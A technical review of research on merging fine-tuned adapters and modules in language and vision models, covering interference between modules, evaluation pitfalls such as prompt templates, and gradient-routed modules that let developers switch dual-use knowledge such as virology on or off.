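*Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters that each store one document, separates the effect of cross-terms from that of weakened adapters. Shrinking the trained products by a further factor of N, as plain averaging of the factors does, lowered retention on open-book questions by 0.18 to 0.35. With the strengths matched, merging the factors did about as well as, and sometimes slightly better than, adding the products and cutting the sum back to the same rank. But on eight vision tasks, cross-terms still lowered scores by about ten points after the same correction. Adding the products is the safer default, but weakened adapters probably caused part of the damage attributed to cross-terms in earlier comparisons.

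The same confound affects another experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained two adapters that differed in only one unit (one column of B with its row of A). Averaging the two units cut accuracy on one task from 86.2% to 46.2%, while keeping both gave 81.4%. They conclude that a merged adapter can lack room for both skills, but averaging also reduced the product of each unit's own column and row to a quarter of its original size.

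### Shifted activations

Modules can interfere even when they change entirely different weights. For example, a network might have two layers with one weight each, so that its output is the input times w₁ times w₂. Both weights are 1 in the base model, and the input is 1.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Activation entering layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Module A | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
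| Module B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the modules' effects simply added, the network would output 2.5, but it outputs 3. Module B was trained with an activation of 1, and in the merged network it receives 1.5. The two weight changes are orthogonal, as they are for any two modules that change different weights, but that doesn't stop one module's output from becoming the other's input.

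Nonlinear functions allow the same thing inside a single layer. In the threshold neuron of the previous section, modules A and B could each add 0.6 through a different input weight. Their changes would be at right angles, and neither alone would make the neuron fire, but a prompt that activates both inputs would push it past its threshold of 1. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) found that the angles between adapters only weakly predicted their combined performance, and they suspect that interactions in shared nonlinear representations are the reason.

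Keeping adapters' outputs at right angles to one another offers limited protection against interference. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a method that randomly assigns each number in a layer's output to at most one adapter, so the adapters' contributions to that layer can't overlap. But the next layer's weight matrix then mixes those numbers together.

Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, compared the activations entering each layer of individual fine-tuned models with those in a merge of eight image classifiers. Merging shifted the activations in every layer. The shift grew sharply with depth and was larger in the bigger of two models. Shifts near the output can also affect behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, attributes the return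 of hidden reasoning text after a merge to conflicts in the final layers.

The shift is a problem for RegMean, which fits every layer to activations from the unmerged models, although the merged layers before it will supply something different. Chain of Merges corrects this by working forward through the network:

1. Merge the first layer as RegMean does, since merging cannot alter the raw inputs.
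2. Run each task's sample inputs through the merged layer to find what the next layer will actually receive.
3. Merge the next layer using those activations, and repeat until the last layer.

The full method also gives more influence to tasks whose activations suggest that fine-tuning moved the model far from its base. Like RegMean, it needs only one pass of sample data through each model. REPAIR, an older method that Song and Zheng describe, instead renormalises the activations after merging so that their statistics no longer clash.

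Methods that treat each layer separately still have some theoretical support. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a merge can change a task's loss (the error that training minimises). The limit depends on the errors in the individual layers and on how well the method estimates their activations. Small errors in every layer therefore guarantee little damage overall, though large errors may also do little damage.

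### Adapters that read but do not write

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, propose keeping one kind of cross-term and forbidding the other. Their method, READ, adds adapters one at a time. If adapter 1 is already in place and adapter 2 is new, and both have rank 1, the combined weight change is

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂(gA₁ + hA₂),

where g and h are trained numbers. The new adapter may respond to the old one's input directions through B₂A₁, which they call reading. The term B₁A₂, which would send the new adapter's inputs to the old one's outputs, is always zero, so the new adapter cannot "write". With higher ranks, g and h become small square matrices. The steps are:

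1. Rewrite the new adapter's B and A in a standard form that leaves their product unchanged. Many different pairs give the same product, and without this step the result depends on which pair training happened to produce.
2. Freeze the base model, all the adapters and the links between the old ones.
3. Train only g and h, in one pass over data from both the old tasks and the new one.
4. Add the finished weight change to the base weights.

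Adding a sixth adapter to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way means training only 21,504 numbers.

The term B₁A₁ never changes, but the layer's output is the sum of all the terms, and B₂(gA₁ + hA₂) is generally not zero on an old task's inputs. Li, Yang and colleagues' argument that the old skills are preserved by construction therefore holds for B₁A₁ but not for the layer's output. If B₂ shares directions with B₁, as tends to happen with the adapters that Tang and Yang studied, the new adapter still alters the old one's outputs. Protection then has to come from step 3, where training on the old tasks' data penalises such damage.

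READ averaged 0.774 across four groups of tasks and two models, while the best of fourteen other methods, chosen separately for each case, averaged 0.702. Most of the gain over ordinary merges probably comes from READ's short training run on all the tasks' data, which those merges did not have. Varying the standard form and the direction of the links made little difference to the scores, with all six versions within 0.017 of each other. The standard form did make results more consistent, reducing the spread between equivalent versions of the same adapters from 2.8 points to 0.7.

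### How newer comparisons rate the older methods

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models. The table shows their results for merges of twelve versions alongside two other comparisons. Scores in different columns are not on the same scale.

| Method | Eight image tasks, accuracy (Li, Peng and colleagues) | Twelve language models, change from base in points (Hitit and colleagues) | Three to six classification adapters, average score (Li, Yang and colleagues) |
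|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors (2022) | 68.9% | +1.02 | 0.458 |
| RegMean (2022) | – | – | 0.684 |
| TIES (2023) | 72.6% | +0.13 | 0.414 |
| DARE (2023) | 65.8% | – | 0.458 |
| TSV-Merge (2025) | 84.0% | −2.36 | – |
| Iso-C (2025) | 83.1% | −5.36 | – |
| READ (2026) | – | – | 0.774 |

The SVD methods perform much better than the others on image tasks but degrade the language models. Hitit and colleagues attribute the difference to the modules' update directions, which are distinct and coherent in image classifiers for eight separate tasks but overlap and conflict in public fine-tunes of language models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the weights several times further from the base model than the other methods did. Iso-C raises weak directions to average strength, which helps when those directions encode a skill but hurts when they are noise.

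However, they measured performance on general benchmarks rather than retention, and only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their base model on those benchmarks. They also ran TIES with a mixing weight of 0.1 and kept only the largest 10% of changes, so the merged model stayed close to the base model and its scores had little room to rise or fall.

Other recent work on language models reports worse results for TIES and DARE. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that both caused severe losses in areas such as tool use, while simple averaging of carefully chosen models was more stable. In preliminary tests in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026), TIES on its own consistently failed to produce usable output. RegMean, an older method, has done better. It was the strongest of the fourteen methods compared with READ in 18 of 32 cases, ahead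 of several published in 2025 and 2026.

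## How much is lost when modules are combined, and how the prompt changes the answer

The earliest results for adding task vectors suggested that combining modules loses very little accuracy. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues merged image classifiers and compared each merged model's accuracy on a task with that of a model fine-tuned for that task alone. Merging two task vectors kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%.

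That ratio includes accuracy that the base model already had. Suppose the base model gets 60% of a task's questions right, the fine-tuned model 90% and the merge 82%. The merge has 91% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but it kept only 22 of the 30 points that fine-tuning added, so its retention is 73%.

Later work has also found that the good results depend on favourable conditions. Image tasks have inputs that rarely overlap, and Ilharco and colleagues tuned the mixing weight. When Sommariva and colleagues left every mixing weight at 1, their merge of eight image tasks did worse than the base model. In the small language model that Khan and colleagues studied, the best merge of four skills had 76% retention.

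### Merging specialists in different fields

In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) measured losses in much larger language models. They used 85 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, each specialised in code, maths, multilingual questions or answering questions using retrieved documents. For each merge, they combined an expert in one field with one, two or three specialists from other fields, then scored the result on the expert's field.

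Bolton and colleagues' SimMerge uses a small neural network, trained on the results of 240 merged pairs, to choose how to merge models. Its inputs are measurements taken before merging, such as how much two models' predictions differ on sample prompts and how far apart their weights are. The network picks one of three merging methods: plain averaging, TIES, or SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For three or more models, it also picks the merging order.

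| Models merged | Score compared with the expert | Score compared with the other specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Two | −14.5% | +28.0% |
| Three | −16.0% | +17.7% |
| Four | −17.9% | +15.7% |

A merge of two language models lost 14.5% of the expert's score, while Ilharco and colleagues' pairs of image tasks lost 1.1%. The 14.5% loss was the best result in the language-model study, where every fixed merging method lost more.

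The averages combine fields with very different results. For each merge, Bolton and colleagues calculate how much of the gap it closed between a specialist from another field and the expert in the field being tested. This resembles retention, except that it starts from the other specialist's score instead of the base model's. When SimMerge chose the method for each pair, the merges closed 94% of the gap in maths and 84% in code, but only 47% in multilingual questions and 35% in retrieval. Using TIES for every pair closed 83% of the gap in maths, but in multilingual questions the merge did worse than the specialist from another field. Averaging was the best method for 96 of the 240 training pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56.

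The loss grew by only another 3.4 percentage points from two models to four, which may be partly because the models were merged one at a time with equal weights. With plain averaging, this gives the last model added half the total weight, however many others there are. The first two models have a weight of one half each, which falls to a quarter each when a third model is added at one half. A fourth would also enter at one half.

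Order did make a large difference. In three-way merges, Bolton and colleagues kept SimMerge's choice of methods and compared its order with a random one. SimMerge's order closed 47 percentage points more of the gap in code, 21 more in retrieval, 16 more in maths and 11 more in multilingual questions. They attribute this to merging methods whose results depend on the order, but the unequal weights probably contribute. SimMerge also takes the target field as an input, so it can favour that field's expert at the expense of the others.

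Larger models seem to lose less. In three-way merges of a 111-billion-parameter model, SimMerge's choices lost 7.8% compared with the expert, and the fixed methods lost 12.4% to 14.5%.

### Merging whatever people have published

The fine-tuned models that people share online don't divide neatly into fields. The merges of public Llama and Qwen models by Hitit and colleagues, whose comparison of merging methods appeared in the previous section, also show how results change with the number of models. For each of four base models, they drew 15 random subsets each of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, added the full set of twelve, and averaged accuracy over sixteen general benchmarks. These are the results for plain addition of task vectors:

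| Fine-tuned versions merged | Share that beat the base model | Average change from the base model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.93 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

A typical fine-tuned version was about a point worse than its base model, yet merging twelve of them produced a model a point better than the base. A forecast based on separate tests would have been wrong, because if the effects on accuracy were additive, the merge would have made the model worse. Hitit and colleagues' formula adds the twelve changes at full strength, which would have meant a loss of about 13 points. Their discussion instead describes the method as effectively averaging the changes, which would still have meant a loss of about 1 point. The explanation may be that each version's damage is different and largely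 cancels in the merge, while improvements that several versions share remain.

The gains from merging are small. For three of the four base models, merges of four or more versions were on average better than the best single version. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, one unusually strong version outperformed every merge of four or more.

Averages over sixteen benchmarks are also a poor guide to any one skill. Iso-C had the worst average but the largest gain on a single benchmark, 13% on a test of physical reasoning. In a separate experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged only maths and medical models. The combined merge did nearly as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone, which fits their view that conflicting training caused the problems in the main experiment.

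### Losses that each adapter causes alone

A merge can lose a skill because the modules interact, or because one module damages that skill even when used alone. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to test each module alone on the same benchmark.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) provide most of the numbers for one such comparison in *Audit Before You Merge*. They used several methods to merge four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. They tested the merged models on the maths problems of GSM8K and on HumanEval, 164 programming problems graded by running the model's code.

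| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters, mixing weight 1 | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters, mixing weight 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

The standard error is about 1.3 points for GSM8K and 3.9 for HumanEval, so small differences between rows mean little.

At a mixing weight of 1, the merge lost about 10.5 points on GSM8K. Tested alone, the maths adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general language adapter by 5.3 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These effects sum to −10.6 points, so the loss looks additive, with no clear sign of interference. The comparison is rough because the code adapter's figure comes from a later run in which the full merge scored about a point higher. If the errors in the scores are independent, the estimated interaction has a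 standard error of about 5 points. For HumanEval, Aharon and colleagues report a separate effect only for the code adapter, which lowered the score by 3.0 points, so their results don't show how much of the merge's 18-point loss came from interaction.

The maths adapter, which made the model worse at maths problems, was trained on harder, competition-style ones. It raised the score on those by one point, which is within the margin of error. Aharon and colleagues used 200 practice questions from GSM8K to search for the best mixing weight for each adapter. The best weight they found for the maths adapter was −0.5, which means subtracting half of it. On the full test, the merge with the weights from this search scored 67.2%, better than the full-strength merge but worse than using 0.5 for all four adapters.

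Halving the mixing weights removed nearly all of the GSM8K loss. The half-strength merge scored 70.5%, whereas it would have scored about 65.5% if the damage grew in proportion to the mixing weight. No adapter clearly improved GSM8K alone, so this score doesn't show that the merge kept the adapters' skills. Leaving all four adapters out would have scored just as well. Aharon and colleagues note that this partly explains why simple methods do so well in their comparison. The experiment mainly measures how well a merge protects the base model's abilities.

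A smaller test on another model, Mistral-7B, gave a different pattern. A maths adapter alone raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points and a general adapter alone lowered it by 13.3, so adding the two effects predicts a loss of 10.4 points. The merged model lost 5.1 points. The difference is about 5 points, or roughly two standard errors, so adding separate results can also overstate a loss.

### Defective adapters

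Faulty modules can make merging look much more harmful than it is. Before choosing their four adapters, Aharon and colleagues rejected two others advertised for the same model. One had weight changes so close to zero that it did nothing. The other had been trained on an earlier model, Llama-3, so its weight changes were meant for different base weights.

They later added the rejected adapters to the four sound ones to measure the damage each did. In this rerun, the four sound adapters merged together scored 61.5% on GSM8K. Adding the near-zero adapter lowered the score to 61.2%, and adding the one trained on Llama-3 lowered it to 38.1%. Their original four, which included both faulty adapters, had scored 21.7 points below the base model, compared with 9.2 points below for the sound four in the same rerun. A researcher who didn't check the adapters would have attributed the whole loss to merging.

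This check made much more difference than the better merging method they tried. Replacing the faulty adapters gained 12 points, while the merging method gained 2 points over plain addition on the sound set. That method removes the part of each new adapter that overlaps with the output directions of earlier ones.

Faults like this are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. On ten short prompts, the adapter trained on Llama-3 changed the model's predictions about as much as a sound adapter does. The reliable check was to read the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file, which was correct even though the download page was misleading. Such mismatches seem common. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 adapters at random from searches for two base models, and only six both matched the intended model and had meaningfully large weight changes. Many of the others may work well on the model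 they were trained for.

### Measuring the interaction itself

Zhu and colleagues designed a measurement that separates interactions from the modules' own effects. They trained adapters for maths, code, general instructions and safety, repeating each training run with three random seeds, and later added summarisation and translation. For each pair of adapters and each kind of prompt, the procedure is:

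1. Rescale all the weight changes to the same overall size.
2. Merge the pair at every combination of the mixing weights 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2, which gives a grid of 7 × 7 models.
3. Give each model 60 prompts and record its probabilities for the first token of its answer.
4. For each merge, compute the additive prediction in logits from the two modules alone at the same mixing weights.
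5. Measure how far the merge's probabilities are from the additive prediction, and how far they are from the base model's.
6. Average each distance over the prompts and over the 36 merges in which both modules are active, then divide the first average by the second.

The result is the interaction ratio. A ratio of 5% means the merge's departure from additivity is 5% as large as its total shift from the base model.

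Step 4 matters because the half-strength merge above suggests that a module's effect may not grow in proportion to its mixing weight. The prediction for a merge at weights 0.6 and 0.8 uses module A alone at 0.6 and module B alone at 0.8, so a disproportionate change in either module's own effect isn't counted as interaction.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

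JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

where the sums run over all possible tokens. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no tokens in common. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.50. Each module alone raises the first token to 0.88, so the additive prediction for the pair is 0.98. If the merge actually gives 0.88, its distance from the prediction is about 0.02 and its distance from the base model is about 0.09, which makes the interaction ratio about 25%.

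A ratio like this is hard to interpret on its own, so Zhu and colleagues mainly compare code plus safety with code plus maths. Both pairs contain the same code adapter, so any difference between them must come from the second adapter or from how it combines with the first. The rescaling in step 1 removes another possible cause, the size of the weight changes. A small change leaves the model close to the base and can look additive for that reason alone. Because of the rescaling, the merged models are not quite the ones a developer would build, but the main results were similar at the adapters' original sizes.

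For reference, they also combined a code adapter with a random weight change of the same size, which gave ratios between 0.1% and 0.5%. Combining two code adapters trained with different seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts. The researchers had expected almost no interaction, but this was higher than the ratio for code plus safety. The second code adapter pushes the model further in much the same direction, where its response may level off, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that two modules conflict.

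### The same merge on different prompts

These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Prompts | Pair | Distance from additive prediction | Distance from base model | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code + maths | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | Code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Maths | Code + maths | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Maths | Code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |

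On code prompts, the ratio for code plus safety is 6.0 percentage points higher than for code plus maths. On maths prompts, the difference is 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who used only maths prompts would conclude that the two pairs combine equally well.

The first column of distances shows that, on maths prompts, code plus safety still departs from its additive prediction 2.4 times as far as code plus maths does. But it also moves 2.3 times as far from the base model, so the two pairs have about the same interaction relative to their total effect, even though their absolute interactions differ.

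Zhu and colleagues found the difference on code prompts in all five settings they tested, which were three sizes of Qwen2.5, a fully fine-tuned version of the smallest, and Llama-3.1-8B. It ranged from 4.4 to 9.5 points. The lack of a difference on maths prompts held for the two smaller Qwen models but not for the 7-billion-parameter one, where the difference was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.2).

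Before training the summarisation and translation adapters, Zhu and colleagues wrote down a prediction that pairing either with safety or instructions would give higher ratios than pairing either with maths. They compared each of the four pairs in the first group with each of the two in the second, and all eight comparisons came out as predicted when they averaged over six kinds of prompt. The closest was 9.4% against 8.5%. The design allowed only twelve ways of assigning the labels, so even this result has a p-value of 0.083.

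Averaging over prompts also hides large differences between prompt types. The predictions were right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only six on translation prompts, four on code prompts and three on maths prompts. The pair with the highest average, safety plus translation, had a ratio of 3.8% on maths prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts. A single interaction figure for a pair of modules therefore means little unless the evaluator states which prompts produced it.

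### The training template

Language models usually receive a request inside a template, which is fixed text that marks where the instruction begins and where the answer should start. Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters with one such template, called Alpaca. They then took 60 public code prompts and presented them in three ways:

| Presentation of the same 60 prompts | Code + safety minus code + maths (points) | 95% interval |
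|---|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Template from the adapters' training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Chat template the adapters had not seen | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template shrank the difference by a factor of twenty. The researchers had predicted that the Qwen models' chat template would do the same, but it made the difference larger than it was with no template.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by the first author alone, explains why the ratio falls with the training template. The template increases the ratio's denominator, the distance between the merge and the base model, about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The numerator, the distance from the additive prediction, does not shrink and in some cases grows. This makes sense if the template triggers the behaviour that both adapters learned in training, which changes the start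 of the answer a great deal. Two other instruction templates also increased the denominator and lowered the ratio in all 18 comparisons, while an ordinary piece of text of the same length did not.

The interaction therefore remains under the training template, but it is small compared with everything else the modules do. Evaluators should report both distances, because they will miss the interaction if they report only the ratio. The effect also depends on the number of modules. Zhu found that pairs look almost perfectly additive under the training template, with an average ratio of 0.3%, but that the ratio rises to 20% for four modules and 82% for six.

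### What this means for benchmark tests

Evaluators often run benchmarks in the prompt template that a model was trained with. This is a fair test of how the model handles requests in that template, but a poor guide to how it handles others, such as unfinished code from a text editor or prompts from a program with its own format. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merges on raw prompts of the kinds users will send, and comparing each pair of modules with another pair that shares one of them.

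The prompt format also affects ordinary scores, which makes losses from different studies hard to compare. Hitit and colleagues used no chat templates, even for models trained for chat. When Aharon and colleagues switched from the standard GSM8K test to their own prompt with worked examples, on the first 500 questions, the base model's score rose from 70.7% to 81.4%, and the loss from merging four adapters at full strength grew from 10.5 points to 13.8. They left out their HumanEval results for Mistral-7B because the standard format gave the base model a score of 4.3%, compared with a published score of about 30%.

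Zhu and colleagues also looked for interactions in the share of programming problems the models solve at the first attempt. On an extended version of HumanEval, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code plus safety than for code plus maths (interval −2.4 to 12.6). On a second set of problems, the difference was −0.2 points (interval −2.7 to 2.4). They conclude that tests of this kind don't detect what their ratio measures. The HumanEval result is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because its interval includes zero and an effect larger than any in their main results on code prompts.

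Another limit of the study is that the ratio uses only the first token of an answer, and many answers that begin the same way end differently. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference answers, the difference between the two pairs fell to 3.7 points on public code prompts. On public maths prompts, where the first token had shown almost no difference, it was 1.9 points and clearly above zero. The study used three random seeds, which are enough to check that a result keeps its sign but too few for a strong statistical test, and its models are small by current standards. Zhu and colleagues tested the unseen chat template only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and only with code prompts. The additive prediction is a valid comparison only for merges that add weight changes. With TIES, which shrinks the combined change, the ratio rose everywhere and stopped following the pattern across prompts.

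### Lost skill without interaction

A merge can fail even when its interaction ratio is low, and a high ratio doesn't explain why a merge failed. Zhu tested this on a clearly failed merge of six adapters at a mixing weight of 1.5. Its scores on simple code tasks were 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 with the three training seeds, down from about 0.9 for the code adapter alone.

Zhu then ran the base model, each single-adapter model and the merge side by side to calculate what the activations at a chosen layer would be if the six adapters' effects simply added. Replacing the merge's activations with these additive ones removes the interaction at that point. Making this replacement once, near the end of the network, did not change the code scores for any of the three seeds. Making it for every token, at up to three late layers, produced scores between 0.25 and 0.39, slightly better for one merge and worse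 for the other two. None came close to the single-adapter models' scores.

So the loss came mostly from the six weight changes themselves, which together altered the model too much even when Zhu made their effects on its activations additive. The GSM8K loss that Aharon and colleagues found also looked additive, although in their study single adapters had already shown damage when tested alone. In both studies, lowering the mixing weights helped more reliably than removing interactions. When Zhu merged three adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, code scores fell further with each increase in the mixing weight, and at a weight of 2 they were 23% to 30% below the single adapters' scores.

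The interaction ratio was also a poor guide to which merging method works best. In the failed six-adapter merge, replacing plain addition with TIES gave the best code score, 0.84, and the highest ratio, 93%. DARE gave a score of 0.18 and a ratio of 67%. Part of this mismatch comes from comparing each method with its own additive prediction. When Zhu used one common prediction for all four methods tested, their ratios differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The distance between the merged model's activations and those of the single-adapter models was a simpler and much better guide. It ranked the methods almost perfectly on the smaller model, and on the larger one it matched their order on both GSM8K and HumanEval in the most damaged merges.

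## Modules trained to be switched on and off

Separately trained modules cannot adjust to one another during training. An alternative is to build the modules into a model from the start and switch them on and off throughout training. The rest of the network then learns to work with or without them, so tests of single modules could better predict how combinations behave.

The main example is gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Roland and colleagues used this method for the model they presented in July 2026, which has modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Two other designs, FlexOlmo and EMO, use a router to choose among many blocks, and the developer can remove some of these blocks after training.

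### How GRAM confines knowledge to a module

For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the prediction error. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and other researchers introduced in 2024, updates only some of the weights, depending on the kind of text in the batch. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a refined version with a single removable part. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, let articles labelled as biology update only a reserved set of weights, and then set those weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with a model that had learned biology in the usual way. When a standard unlearning method was used to suppress a model's biology knowledge after training, that model needed 13 million tokens to catch up.

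GRAM has several removable parts, the small modules that sit beside the always-on main block (the core block) in each layer. Each training batch contains either general text or text from one module's domain:

1. For a batch of virology text, the core block and the virology module are on and the other modules are off. The virology module always learns from the batch. The core block and the other shared weights, such as the attention layers, learn from it only with a set probability, the auxiliary spread.
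2. For a batch of general text, the core block is on and the shared weights always learn. With a second set probability, the core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.
3. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on.

A low auxiliary spread keeps virology knowledge out of the shared weights. Core robustness trains the core block to work with a module's output added to its own. In this standard version of GRAM, no training batch has two modules on at once.

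### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text and express the result as a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each kind of text as training goes on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To these records they fit the curve

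L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards converts any loss into a number of baseline training steps. A model's compute ratio is the number of steps that corresponds to its loss, divided by the number that corresponds to the baseline's final loss.

For example, suppose that for virology text A is 10, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) = 3.98. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached after 5,000 steps, the compute ratio is 0.5. The two losses differ by only 7%. The model without the module gives the right token a probability about a quarter lower on (geometric) average, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone.

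The ratio can exceed 1, and it stays well above 0 even for a domain the model never saw, because general text teaches most of the grammar and vocabulary in, for example, a virology paper. The useful comparison for a removed domain is therefore a separate model trained from scratch without that domain's text (data filtering).

### Results with at most one module on

The smallest experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. The model had 26 million parameters, with separate modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and three other methods. For the LoRA comparison, they trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained one adapter per topic on a mix of that topic's stories and general ones. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that developers apply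 to a finished model. The last column gives the ratio after a short round of fine-tuning on the removed topics, which imitates an attacker trying to restore them.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
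| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of data filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. The LoRA model had lower ratios on removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories, so part of that difference comes from a weaker model rather than cleaner removal. When given a story opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

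The same stories show the effect of each probability. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With core robustness at 0, the ratio for general stories was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on, so a module trained only on its own topic interfered with everything else. With core robustness between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. Performance no longer depended on whether a module was on, but it was lower than the 0.98 reached with core robustness at 0 and every module off. At 1, the core block depended on having a module on, and switching them all off lowered the ratio to 0.79.

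Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 changed little. General performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on retained topics at 0.89 to 0.91. Performance on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising somewhat as the same amount of special text was spread over more topics. The number of active parameters didn't change, which suggests that these tests, too, had at most one module on. They show that a model can hold 20 separate modules, but they don't establish whether those modules can run together.

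Roland and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of the four dual-use domains. GRAM and LoRA again roughly matched data filtering on general, retained and removed text. With only the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98 with GRAM and 0.95 with LoRA. They then fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens from a removed domain, a little over 1% of that domain's training text. This mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, but GRAM, LoRA and data filtering resisted it well. An attacker with more resources would probably recover some of the knowledge from any of these models, including the filtered one.

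GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training text carried no domain label. Data filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so those models learned the dual-use material anyway and had a ratio of 0.85 on removed domains, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because, once labelled examples have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology text mostly updates that module too, an effect that Shilov and colleagues also describe. This version of GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled batches, so the modules were trained together, but the researchers tested it only with every module off.

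They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and tested them with only virology switched on. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to data filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed domains widened as the models grew. These results are compute ratios, which compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones.

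GRAM's scaling results also come from two training procedures. In the smaller models, gradients from general text leaked into the modules' updates. The researchers fixed this for the largest model, which has 5 billion parameters, and they attribute its unexpected jump in retained performance to the fix. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the fix raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed domains. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

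### All four modules at once

These results all come from models with one module on or none. The claim about combinations is based on a separate comparison, in which Roland and colleagues tested the 800-million-parameter model with only the virology module on and then with all four modules on. GRAM predicted virology text about equally well in both settings, although it had never been trained with more than one module on. When the researchers summed all four LoRA adapters, performance fell on every kind of text.

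They conclude that GRAM supports arbitrary subsets of its modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes a model that developers can configure in 16 different ways. That is the correct number of switch settings, but the reported measurements cover only six of them:

| Modules on | Possible configurations | Configurations with reported results |
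|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

Results for the ten configurations with two or three modules are inferred, and for retained skills the inference is fairly good. If adding a module can only lower the virology score or leave it unchanged, then the score with the virology and cybersecurity modules on must lie between the scores with virology alone and with all four, which are nearly equal. That assumption could be wrong. For instance, the cybersecurity module might lower the virology score and the nuclear module might raise it again, which would give the same result with all four on.

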